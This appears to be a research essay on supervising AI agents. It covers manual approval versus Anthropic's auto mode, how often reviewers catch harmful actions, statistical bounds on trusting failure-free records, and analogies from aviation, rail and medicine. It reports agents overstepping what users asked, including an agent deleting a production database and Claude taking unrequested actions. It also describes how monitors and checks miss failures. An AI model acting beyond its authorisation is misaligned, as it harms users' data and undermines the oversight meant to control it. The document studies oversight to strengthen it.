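Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product, and it benefits if people are comfortable giving Claude more authority. It says users at companies that adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It does not explain how it chose the dangerous commands, and a different selection could have produced a different gap. Anthropic does seem to trust the result, since its staff told Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI, that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

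The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have assumed that the test environment contained nothing valuable and reasonably approved commands they would reject at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger, but either would have to be very large to close a gap between 14% and 89%.

A more serious limit is that Anthropic compared auto mode with "an average user clicking through prompts". Since each tester faced only one dangerous command, the 13.6% catch rate could mean that everyone catches about one in seven such commands, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them. In the second case, a company could catch most dangerous commands by choosing its reviewers carefully. The study supports changing the default for a typical user, but not telling a careful reviewer to stop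 reviewing.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged auto mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if it were no safer.

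The check did less well on an earlier set of real cases. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company reports testing it on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. (It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. This figure matters because a check that blocked everything would miss nothing.)

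Some of the 52 cases were included only because an employee rejected the action, so the set can't show whether people would have done better. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That is good advice for a reviewer who can catch more than about 83% of harmful actions. No group in these experiments did that well, but none tested specialists reviewing a few important changes to their own systems.

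### What a prompt tells the reviewer

People caught far more in an independent experiment with clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Much of what they let through was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved and many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the actions that went beyond the task.

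Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, whereas a coding agent's prompt often contains a technical command. His participants also saw only 18 requests, and more than a third were improper, which gave them good reason to stay alert. Real agents overstep much less often, so Yan's result is probably close to the best that untrained people would do.

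A second group in the experiment saw fewer prompts because a model approved eight routine actions itself and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven improper ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the improper actions, no better than the group that saw every action. Fatigue was therefore not the main problem here, and many participants agreed to actions nobody had asked for.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or make the assistant ask first. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the improper requests that reached them, and blocked only about 40% of the improper actions overall. The comparison is slightly weaker for this group because Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment. All three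 groups said they felt in control, so that feeling, like the confidence of Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers, is a poor measure of whether oversight works.

Unclear prompts also appear in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Better wording could help in those 31 cases, but not in the 80 where the user never saw a prompt.

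Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not necessarily careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

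The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secret files without reviewing them closely. The answers are self-reported and the sample was not representative, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

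### How experienced users supervise

People who use Claude Code a lot seem to move away from approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

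Anthropic thinks that these users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This is plausible, but experienced users may instead be giving the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also started everyone on manual approval at the time, so new users may not yet have found the setting they preferred. Few of the interruptions were clearly about safety. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), followed by cases where it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

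The study shows what experienced users do, but not that their way is safer, because it did not measure whether sessions with more interruptions ended with less damage. Interrupting works when an agent goes wrong gradually and a person can see it happening. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, which the agent deleted with a single command. Software is also unusually easy to check, because developers can run a program and see whether it works. Lawyers or doctors may need as long to check an agent's work as to do the work themselves.

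Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the experiments mostly support it. Under a rule requiring human approval, a tester's approval of a dangerous command after 50 others would count as adequate oversight.

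### Which decisions need a person

Sending more requests to a person can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500. In its model, routine requests use up attention that the dangerous one needs, so the safest policy refers fewer than all of them. The results come from a model and not from a study of real reviewers, but Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that a reviewer who sees hundreds of requests catches 5% of the dangerous ones, and one who sees only a few catches 17%. If an automated filter refers 89% of dangerous actions and few others, the less busy reviewer stops

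$$0.89 \times 0.17 \approx 15\%$$

of all dangerous actions, three times as many as the busy one, even though the filter misses some.

But 15% is much worse than the 89% that the filter would stop if it blocked those actions outright. A person who approves most requests out of habit can undo nearly all the benefit of an automated check. A blocked action should therefore stay blocked unless someone has a specific reason to allow it. Auto mode mostly works this way. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route, but repeated blocks return the user to manual approval.

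Irreversible actions, the clearest case for human review, seem to be rare. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, only two or three of an agent's 300 daily changes would be irreversible, and reviewing them would take about 12 minutes, compared with 25 hours for all 300. The true share among changes is probably higher, because the sample also included actions that only read data, and a model made the estimate from limited context. But even at ten times the rate, one person could review all the irreversible changes in two hours.

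People should also decide what the user meant, because the user knows better than any model whether "clean this up" included deleting old files. Auto mode's known misses mostly involved whether the user had consented to an action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to pause before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

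Asking some of these questions before the work begins makes sense, because one answer can then settle many later actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms are moving beyond a choice between approving and rejecting. Their alternatives include reviewing plans before execution, having the agent flag irreversible actions, and letting people change a proposed action or redirect the agent during a task. But a plan won't reveal everything the agent will do. For example, a plan for the PocketOS agent's routine task would presumably not have mentioned deleting a database.

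Decisions about the agent's permissions therefore deserve more attention than they usually get. A company makes them rarely and when no task is half finished, and each one limits every later action, including those nobody expects. Someone who understands the system the agent will act on should make them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programming skill helped people find faults, but experience with agents did not.

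For the company whose agent handles invoices, this would mean letting the agent send routine replies without review and leaving the bank's software to enforce the £500 limit. The bookkeeper would confirm any payment to a new supplier or a changed bank account. The approval prompt should show her the old and new account details and any recent payment of the same amount, because an invoice number alone would not have revealed September's duplicate.

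## How much failure-free operation justifies more authority?

Suppose the bookkeeper confirms 300 payments in a row and finds nothing wrong. The company wants to know whether the agent can now pay suppliers without her. People often give machines more authority because of clean records like this one, and statistics can show how strongly such a record supports that decision.

### The zero-failure bound

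Assume that each action fails with the same unknown probability $p$, and that a failure in one action doesn't change the odds for any other. The chance of $n$ actions in a row without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. A clean record would be surprising if the failure rate were high, so it counts as evidence against high rates. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set the chance of a clean record to 5% and solve for $p$:

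$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent makes n payments without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 payments without a failure, the bound is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high, because an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would fail once a day on average. Three days without a failure can't rule out that rate. The agent may be much better than that, but the record is too short to show it.

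The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would produce a record this clean at most 5% of the time. The chance that this agent's failure rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on how common bad agents are. Similarly, the share of Patriot's engagements that were false depended on how many real missiles there were.

Many real gates require far fewer than 300 failure-free actions. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten successes leave failure rates of up to 25.9% plausible. They put the chance that the eleventh action fails lower, at about 8%, if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. Both work for Pheo, which makes controls for agents, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

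A zero-failure gate also rejects some good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 actions has a failure rate one-tenth of the 1% limit, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 actions. The company could instead decide in advance to allow one failure in about 475 actions, which supports the same 1% bound.

### 275 million miles

The same formula gives the best-known figure in the debate over self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as people. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With no deaths at all, the required distance is

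$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles.}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet, at its late-2025 pace of 2 million miles a week, would take a little over two and a half years.

But a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, so it would almost certainly fail the test. Once deaths occur, the required distances are much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it takes 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that they are safer.

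### Counting failures by severity

Less serious events are more common, so it takes less driving to learn about them. Using the same method, Kalra and Paddock find that a fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers, and 1.6 million miles without a crash to show the same for reported crashes. A fleet could meet both standards after 4 million miles and still have driven less than 2% of the distance needed to show the same for deaths. This is why Waymo's crash record is stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths.

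An agent's failures differ in severity too, and a single failure rate hides the difference. Suppose the company will accept an average loss of $L$ per payment, and a failure costs $H$. The failure rate must stay below $L/H$, so the number of clean payments needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{3H}{L}.$$

If the company accepts an average loss of 50p per payment and the bank caps each payment at £500, the company needs 3,000 clean payments. Without the cap, if a bad payment could cost £50,000, it needs 300,000. At 1,000 payments a day, the cap shortens the time needed from ten months to three days.

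Records often leave out what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can intervene when a car's software plans something dangerous. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions and fails four times, twice in each way. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor has to guess how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that such a log can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

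### Even odds of another run as long

The zero-failure bound limits the failure rate but does not directly predict how long the system will keep running without failing. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives that prediction for an observer who knows little about the software except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing.

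They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. Before the test, the observer treats every rate as equally likely, so the prior is $p(\lambda) = 1$ for all positive $\lambda$. The chance of no failure in $t_0$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Multiplying this by the prior, and scaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the observer's belief after the test:

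$$p(\lambda \mid \text{no failures}) = t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}.$$

The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, averaged over this belief:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. An agent that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has even odds of lasting another 1,000. It has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. If the company wanted a 95% chance of no failure, it could count on only about 53 more hours.

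The prior makes a rate between 0 and 1 failures an hour no more likely than one between 1,000 and 1,001. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this is unrealistic, and most observers would start out more optimistic. They therefore ask how optimistic an observer would have to be to conclude, after a system passes a 1,000-hour test, that it has even odds of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the observer must have put the chance at 45.8% before the test. The 1,000 hours raised the estimate by only about four percentage points, so the observer already had nearly all of that confidence.

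### Related trials and easy tasks

All these calculations assume the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 payments came in 30 batches of ten near-identical invoices, and the agent gets each batch either all right or all wrong. The company then has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. An agent that pays the same few suppliers every month could easily have a record like this.

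Actions are also related when later ones build on earlier ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own computing infrastructure. Testers divide the task into steps and start the agent at each one. The record is clean if the agent never succeeds. With four steps and ten failed attempts at each, a clean record supports the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, provided every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts.

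The two figures differ because an agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress can achieve them one at a time. An agent that saves its files between attempts is closer to the second case. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the test cannot show.

An agent's record may also be clean because its tasks were easy. If 15 of the 300 invoices were unusual, the agent has only 15 clean trials on unusual invoices, and its failure rate on them could be as high as 18%. If none were unusual, the record provides no evidence of how the agent would handle them. Littlewood and Strigini therefore require test cases to be statistically representative of real use, which is difficult when users keep finding new work for the agent.

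Human review can make the work look easier than it is. As Taneja and Weber point out, a record of approved actions shows how often the agent and its reviewer fail together, but the company wants to know how often the agent will fail without the reviewer. If the bookkeeper corrects an account number before approving a payment, the payment still appears in the record as a success. The company should count every correction and rejection as the agent's failure. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), an agent system for scientific computing, applies a similar standard by requiring approval for higher-risk actions until there is evidence that the agent can perform them reliably without human correction.

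### Failures nobody noticed

A clean record shows only that nobody detected a failure. If checks catch a share $d$ of failures, $n$ apparently clean actions support an upper bound on the failure rate of about $3/(dn)$. In Anthropic's study, testers rejected about one dangerous command in seven. With a reviewer like that, 300 clean approvals support a bound of about 7%, compared with 1% for a reviewer who catches every failure. A 1% bound would take about 2,100 clean approvals.

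Companies can gather more evidence by running agents through huge numbers of simulated tasks, but the results are only as trustworthy as the checker's ability to notice failures. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, described the same limit in conventional software, after cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible. If there is a 10% chance that an automated checker can't recognise a certain kind of mistake, then even after a million clean runs there is still about a 10% chance that the test would have missed it.

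In real operation, stopping an action also hides what it would have done. Salako and Muhammad note that when a monitor brakes and the car stays safe, the outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. A company has to do the same for each action a reviewer blocks, or it won't know how many would have caused harm.

### Trying until the agent passes

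Many gates require a run of consecutive successes and reset the count to zero after a failure. This sounds strict, but any agent that sometimes succeeds will pass eventually. For an agent with failure rate $p$, the average number of actions before its first clean run of $N$ is

$$\frac{1 - (1-p)^N}{p\,(1-p)^N}.$$

If a gate meant to limit failures to 1% requires 300 consecutive actions without a failure, an agent that fails 2% of the time would pass after about 21,000 actions on average. At 1,000 actions a day, that would take about three weeks.

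Taneja and Weber use this formula to calculate how many approvals their resetting counter would require. For a 5% tolerance, the agent needs 59 clean approvals in a row, and an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time needs 392 reviews on average to achieve that run. They treat this mainly as a burden on the reviewer, but it also means that an agent at the limit, or somewhat over it, will pass if the company waits long enough, so the 95% confidence no longer holds.

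The remedy is to fix the test's length and the permitted number of failures beforehand, and to count every action. If the agent fails, the company should find the cause before starting another test. Companies also need to allow for how many tests they run. Taneja and Weber calculate that an operator testing 100 separate permissions, each at 95% confidence, should expect to grant about five wrongly if none deserves to pass. That is the worst case, but the expected number of wrongly granted permissions still rises with every permission tested.

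### Combining a record with earlier evidence

A company usually knows something about an agent before the test begins. Bayesian statistics can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when the record contains no failures, the answer depends heavily on those probabilities.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. In the version from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states one belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a design target $\epsilon$. Many complete priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

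Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the failure rate is below $p$, which is a less demanding level than $\epsilon$. With no failures, the worst prior places all the favourable belief, $\theta$, exactly at $\epsilon$. It places the rest just above $p$, where a system that breaks the claim is most likely to produce a clean record anyway. After $n$ clean trials, the confidence in the claim is at least

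$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The table shows how many failure-free trials bring this to 95%. For the agent, the claim is a failure rate below 1% and the design target is 0.01%. For the cars, the claim is a death rate no higher than that of human drivers and the target is one-hundredth of the human rate. Zhao and colleagues calculated the mileages for 10% and 90%, and the other figures follow from the same formula.

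| Confidence in the target before the test | Clean actions needed | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 520 | 476 million |
| 50% | about 300 | 273 million |
| 90% | about 75 | 69 million |

The zero-failure bound requires about the same test length as starting with even odds that the agent meets its target. Strong earlier evidence cuts that length to a quarter, and weak evidence increases it.

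The result is only as reliable as the 90% figure, which must come from evidence other than the test. One source is experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past uses, an observer with no other information should put its chance of succeeding next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. A company whose last five agents all met their targets could start at 6/7, or 86%, but only if the new agent is like the others. Engineers can't prove the design of machine-learning software correct, so Zhao and colleagues instead draw this evidence from simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify separately.

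The method also can't support a claim stricter than $\epsilon$, however long the failure-free operation, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates. The worst-case prior for one question may be too optimistic for another, so an assessor can't reuse it to predict, for example, the average number of failures. The basic version also assumes independent trials and a constant failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence assumption by including a separate probability that one failure follows another.

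### When the model or the conditions change

A failure-free record applies only to the version of the software that produced it, because even a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no limit on how much worse a bad fix could make a system. They conclude that the only way to gain high confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

How much of the old record still counts depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues take a car that has driven the 69 million miles in the table without a death and then receives a major update. The miles that the updated car must drive to support the same claim are:

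- none, if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse
- about 19 million, if the assessor is 99% sure
- about 170 million, if the assessor is 80% sure.

For the agent with 75 clean actions, the same calculation gives none, about 20 and about 190. At 80%, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met its design target but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor with direct evidence about the new version's design could do better by restarting the calculation from that evidence.

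It is hard to defend being certain, or even 99% confident, in a new language model, given how many companies in Marshall's survey had trouble after replacing one. A company can build confidence by giving the old and new models the same tasks and comparing the results. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a strict rule for such comparisons. Because a better average score could be luck, an agent adopts an update only if the low end of the plausible range of improvement exceeds a margin set in advance. On other protected measures, the low end may show no more than a small decline.

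A failure-free record is weaker evidence when conditions change, even if the software stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven safely through the winter and moves into summer, when fewer dangerous situations arise. They criticise the usual practice of either keeping all the earlier evidence or discarding it. In their illustrative example, the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, yet 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for only about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. Expanding an agent's authority is usually more like moving from summer to winter, because companies do it so that the agent can do harder work.

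### What testing cannot show

Some failures are too rare for any practical test. Critical aircraft equipment must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. By the even-odds result, an observer with no other evidence would need a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years on one aircraft, to have even odds of another billion. Debugging can't solve this problem either. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

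Experts disagree about what to do with requirements like this. Littlewood and Strigini report that some think putting numbers on design faults wastes resources and encourages self-deception. Others argue that since nobody can demonstrate the number, certifying software on good engineering practice alone is justified. Littlewood and Strigini reply that good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable system, and that people can't judge which practices work best without asking how often the resulting systems fail. That seems right, but it leaves the organisation with a number it can't demonstrate by testing.

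The practical solution is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. Under UK nuclear industry guidance, as Littlewood and Strigini described it in 1993, safety cases could not assume that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

Separate mechanisms also make testing easier. Suppose 3,000 clean payments show that the agent makes a harmful payment less than once in 1,000 payments. In another test, a separate check stops all 300 harmful payments, so it probably misses fewer than one in 100. If the two fail independently, a harmful payment gets through less than about once in 100,000 payments. Showing that directly would take 300,000 clean payments.

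But the multiplication is valid only if the agent and the check fail for different reasons. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, partly because some inputs were hard for every team. Similarly, a second AI model that reads the same forged invoice may make the same mistake as the agent. The invoice can't affect a payment cap, because the bank's software enforces the cap without reading the invoice.

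A company can also use a short failure-free record to justify a limited deployment, then expand as the record grows. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new airliner, which might make only about 1,000 test flights before carrying passengers. Those flights can't show that the airliner will be safe over tens of millions of flights, but they can help justify six months of service with a few aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, they help justify the next six with a larger fleet. This limits how many people are at risk while evidence is scarce, although the first passengers still accept more uncertainty than later ones.

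The invoice company could do the same by capping the agent's total payments at £5,000 a day for the first few months, on top of the £500 limit on each payment.

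## What else should be shown before authority is increased?

The bookkeeper's 300 clean payments don't show whether the company could stop the agent partway through a bad run, get the money back, or spot a forged invoice. Aircraft and train regulators have asked for that kind of evidence as well as a good operating record.

### Twin-engine aircraft over oceans

An airliner with two engines must be able to reach an airport on one of them. From 1953, US rules kept twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed. As engines became more reliable, the FAA began approving routes up to 120 minutes away in 1985 and up to 180 in 1988, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008).

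The manufacturer must first qualify each combination of aircraft and engine for extended operations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* usually requires, as a starting point, 250,000 engine-hours of service across the world fleet and few enough in-flight engine shutdowns over the past 12 months. Each airline then needs its own approval. If an airline's shutdown rate later rises above a set level, the Code's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* requires the airline to look for common causes and report to the FAA within 30 days.

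| Longest diversion | World-fleet rate needed for approval | Airline rate that prompts a review | Rough chance of losing both engines on a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 in 12 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 in 52 million |
| Beyond 180 (here 240) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 in 156 million |

The rates are shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. The last column is a simple calculation for an eight-hour flight, on which the two engines run for 16 hours between them. If each engine shuts down at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and the other must then run alone for $T$ hours, the chance of losing both is about

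$$16\lambda \times \lambda T = 16\lambda^2 T.$$

The risk is proportional to the diversion time $T$ and to the square of the shutdown rate, so aircraft that meet the stricter threshold can fly further from an airport at less risk than before.

This gate uses the rate at which single engines shut down, because flights that lose both engines are too rare to count. A rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours would mean five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. A company can do something similar with an agent by counting the wrong drafts that a reviewer caught before they did any harm.

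The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, but Defense Daily, a trade publication, cautions that a common cause can stop both. The maintenance rules address one such cause, a mistake repeated on both engines. An airline generally may not work on the same critical system on both engines during one visit. If it has to, it must use different technicians or have a second qualified person supervise.

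The manufacturer also has to list every shutdown with its cause and, unless the fleet's shutdown rate is already low, show that it has fixed the causes it can. It then makes a test flight on which the crew diverts with one engine out and other important systems failing, because a shutdown record alone would not show that a crew could manage this.

The FAA originally expected an airline to fly 120-minute routes for 12 months before it could fly 180-minute ones. It later allowed accelerated approval without that experience, based on demonstrations and the airline's proven competence, and most approvals between that change and 2008 were accelerated. Strong evidence about the design and the operator can therefore replace part of a track record, as in Zhao and colleagues' calculations.

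An airline that exceeds the review rate does not automatically lose its permission, which makes sense for small fleets. Suppose an airline flies 50,000 engine-hours a year with excellent engines whose true rate is 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. It still has about a 9% chance of two or more shutdowns in a year, and two would put its measured rate at 0.04, above the review level for 180-minute routes.

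### Washington's automatic trains

When Washington's Metro opened in 1976, computers drove its trains, with an operator on board. In 2009 a Red Line train hit the back of another, killing nine people. According to the federal investigation quoted in *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* (Vantuono, 2025), the track circuit under the front train had shown the track as empty, so the control system commanded the second train to travel at 55 mph and was still doing so when they collided.

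Metro suspended automatic operation on every line. Progressive Railroading's *WMATA returns use of ATC on all Metrorail lines* (2025) notes that investigators later found it had not caused the crash. Train detection had failed, and manual driving did not fix that, although it gave operators more chance to react to what they saw ahead. The suspension was a sensible precaution while the cause was unknown, but it is harder to justify for 15 years. Metro brought automatic driving back for some rush-hour trains on the Red Line in April 2015, according to METRO Magazine's *The case for driverless trains by the numbers* (2015), but that return did not last.

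The long manual period made trains slower and more expensive to run. Metro's *Rail Operations and Safety Update* estimated that automatic driving, automatic doors and the original design speeds could together cut running times by about 10%. Its 2025 board presentation, *Automatic Train Operations Update*, projected that automatic operation at those speeds would save about $7 million in the 2026 financial year. Saving that much every year since 2009 would have added up to about $100 million, though the network changed a lot over that time.

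Before Metro could restart automatic operation, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an independent regulator, had to agree that Metro had completed its safety certification and kept its other written safety commitments. The commission did this separately for each rail line, according to its *Annual Report on WMSC Operations* (2026). Its permission also required operators to keep driving by hand in bad weather, near track workers, in rail yards, when trains in both directions shared one track, and in other situations listed in the commission's *Red Signal Overruns* (2024).

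The Red Line returned to automatic operation on 15 December 2024, and trains soon began stopping beyond the end of station platforms. By late January there had been 133 of these overruns, 119 of them in automatic mode, according to the commission's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025).

Metro told its board that 99.97% of its 674,249 automatic stops up to 5 April had been in the right place. That sounds excellent, but human drivers did better. Metro's figures imply about one overrun in 2,200 automatic stops in the first month, compared with about one in 40,000 for trains driven by hand. The automatic rate had improved to about one in 10,000 by late March. (These are estimates, because they assume that Metro made about the same number of automatic stops each day.)

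The commission refused to let the Green Line start on 13 April. It was worried about track workers near the platforms, and its conditions in *Red Signal Overruns* (2025) included extra protection for anyone within 800 feet of the stopping point. It also wanted a formal process for reviewing overruns and a schedule for software updates. Metro replied that other transit agencies did not treat overruns as safety events and that its worker protection did not depend on how a train was driven.

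Before the planned start of automatic operation on the Green Line, Metro had evaluated more than 1,300 station stops, too few to establish how often trains would overrun. At the Red Line's overall rate of about one overrun in 3,200 stops, there was a 66% chance of seeing none in 1,300. The Green and Yellow lines started on 23 May and had 25 overruns in the first ten days, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025). Metro first suspected that operators were misusing two buttons, and later found that one series of railcars was detecting false markers at one station. In June, Metro extended automatic operation to the rest of the system while it was still looking for a full explanation.

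Metro also said that automatic operation protects against trains passing red signals, and that no Red Line train had done so since December. But the commission found that automatic driving could have prevented only six of the 42 cases since January 2021, because most happened in yards, with maintenance vehicles or in situations that require manual driving. At that rate, a few months without a case on one line would be normal whether trains were driven automatically or manually. According to the commission's *Automatic Train Protection ATP Cut Out Inspection* (2026), six more cases occurred in roughly the first three months of 2026, when automatic operation was available on every line.

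Washington officials have since advanced a plan that could let computers fully control the Red Line, as McMurray (2026) reports in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*. The record so far comes from trains with an operator in the cab, so it can't show how the system would perform without one.

### Prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

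The pilot reduces oversight gradually, and the short list limits the harm from a mistake. But if patient numbers alone decided when the stages changed, the system would gain authority after 100 patients even if the physician had corrected 20 of its prescriptions. A limit on corrections would prevent that.

Five hundred patients are also too few to reveal rare problems. If the system makes a dangerous choice for one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 will be affected. The weekly sample may catch such a case later, but only by luck if the sample is small. Checking all patients with unusual histories and sampling the rest would help.

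### Promotion rules for agents

The most explicit promotion rules for AI agents are still proposals. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) treats each of an agent's skills separately. The agent first watches people work, then drafts for practice while a supervisor reviews everything. Later it drafts for real use, and someone approves each result. At the top level, it acts without approval while software monitors it.

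To move up a level after practice begins, the agent must meet conditions on its correction rate $\rho$, the share of its outputs that people had to correct. Weber and Taneja measure this over successive batches of outputs. The rule is

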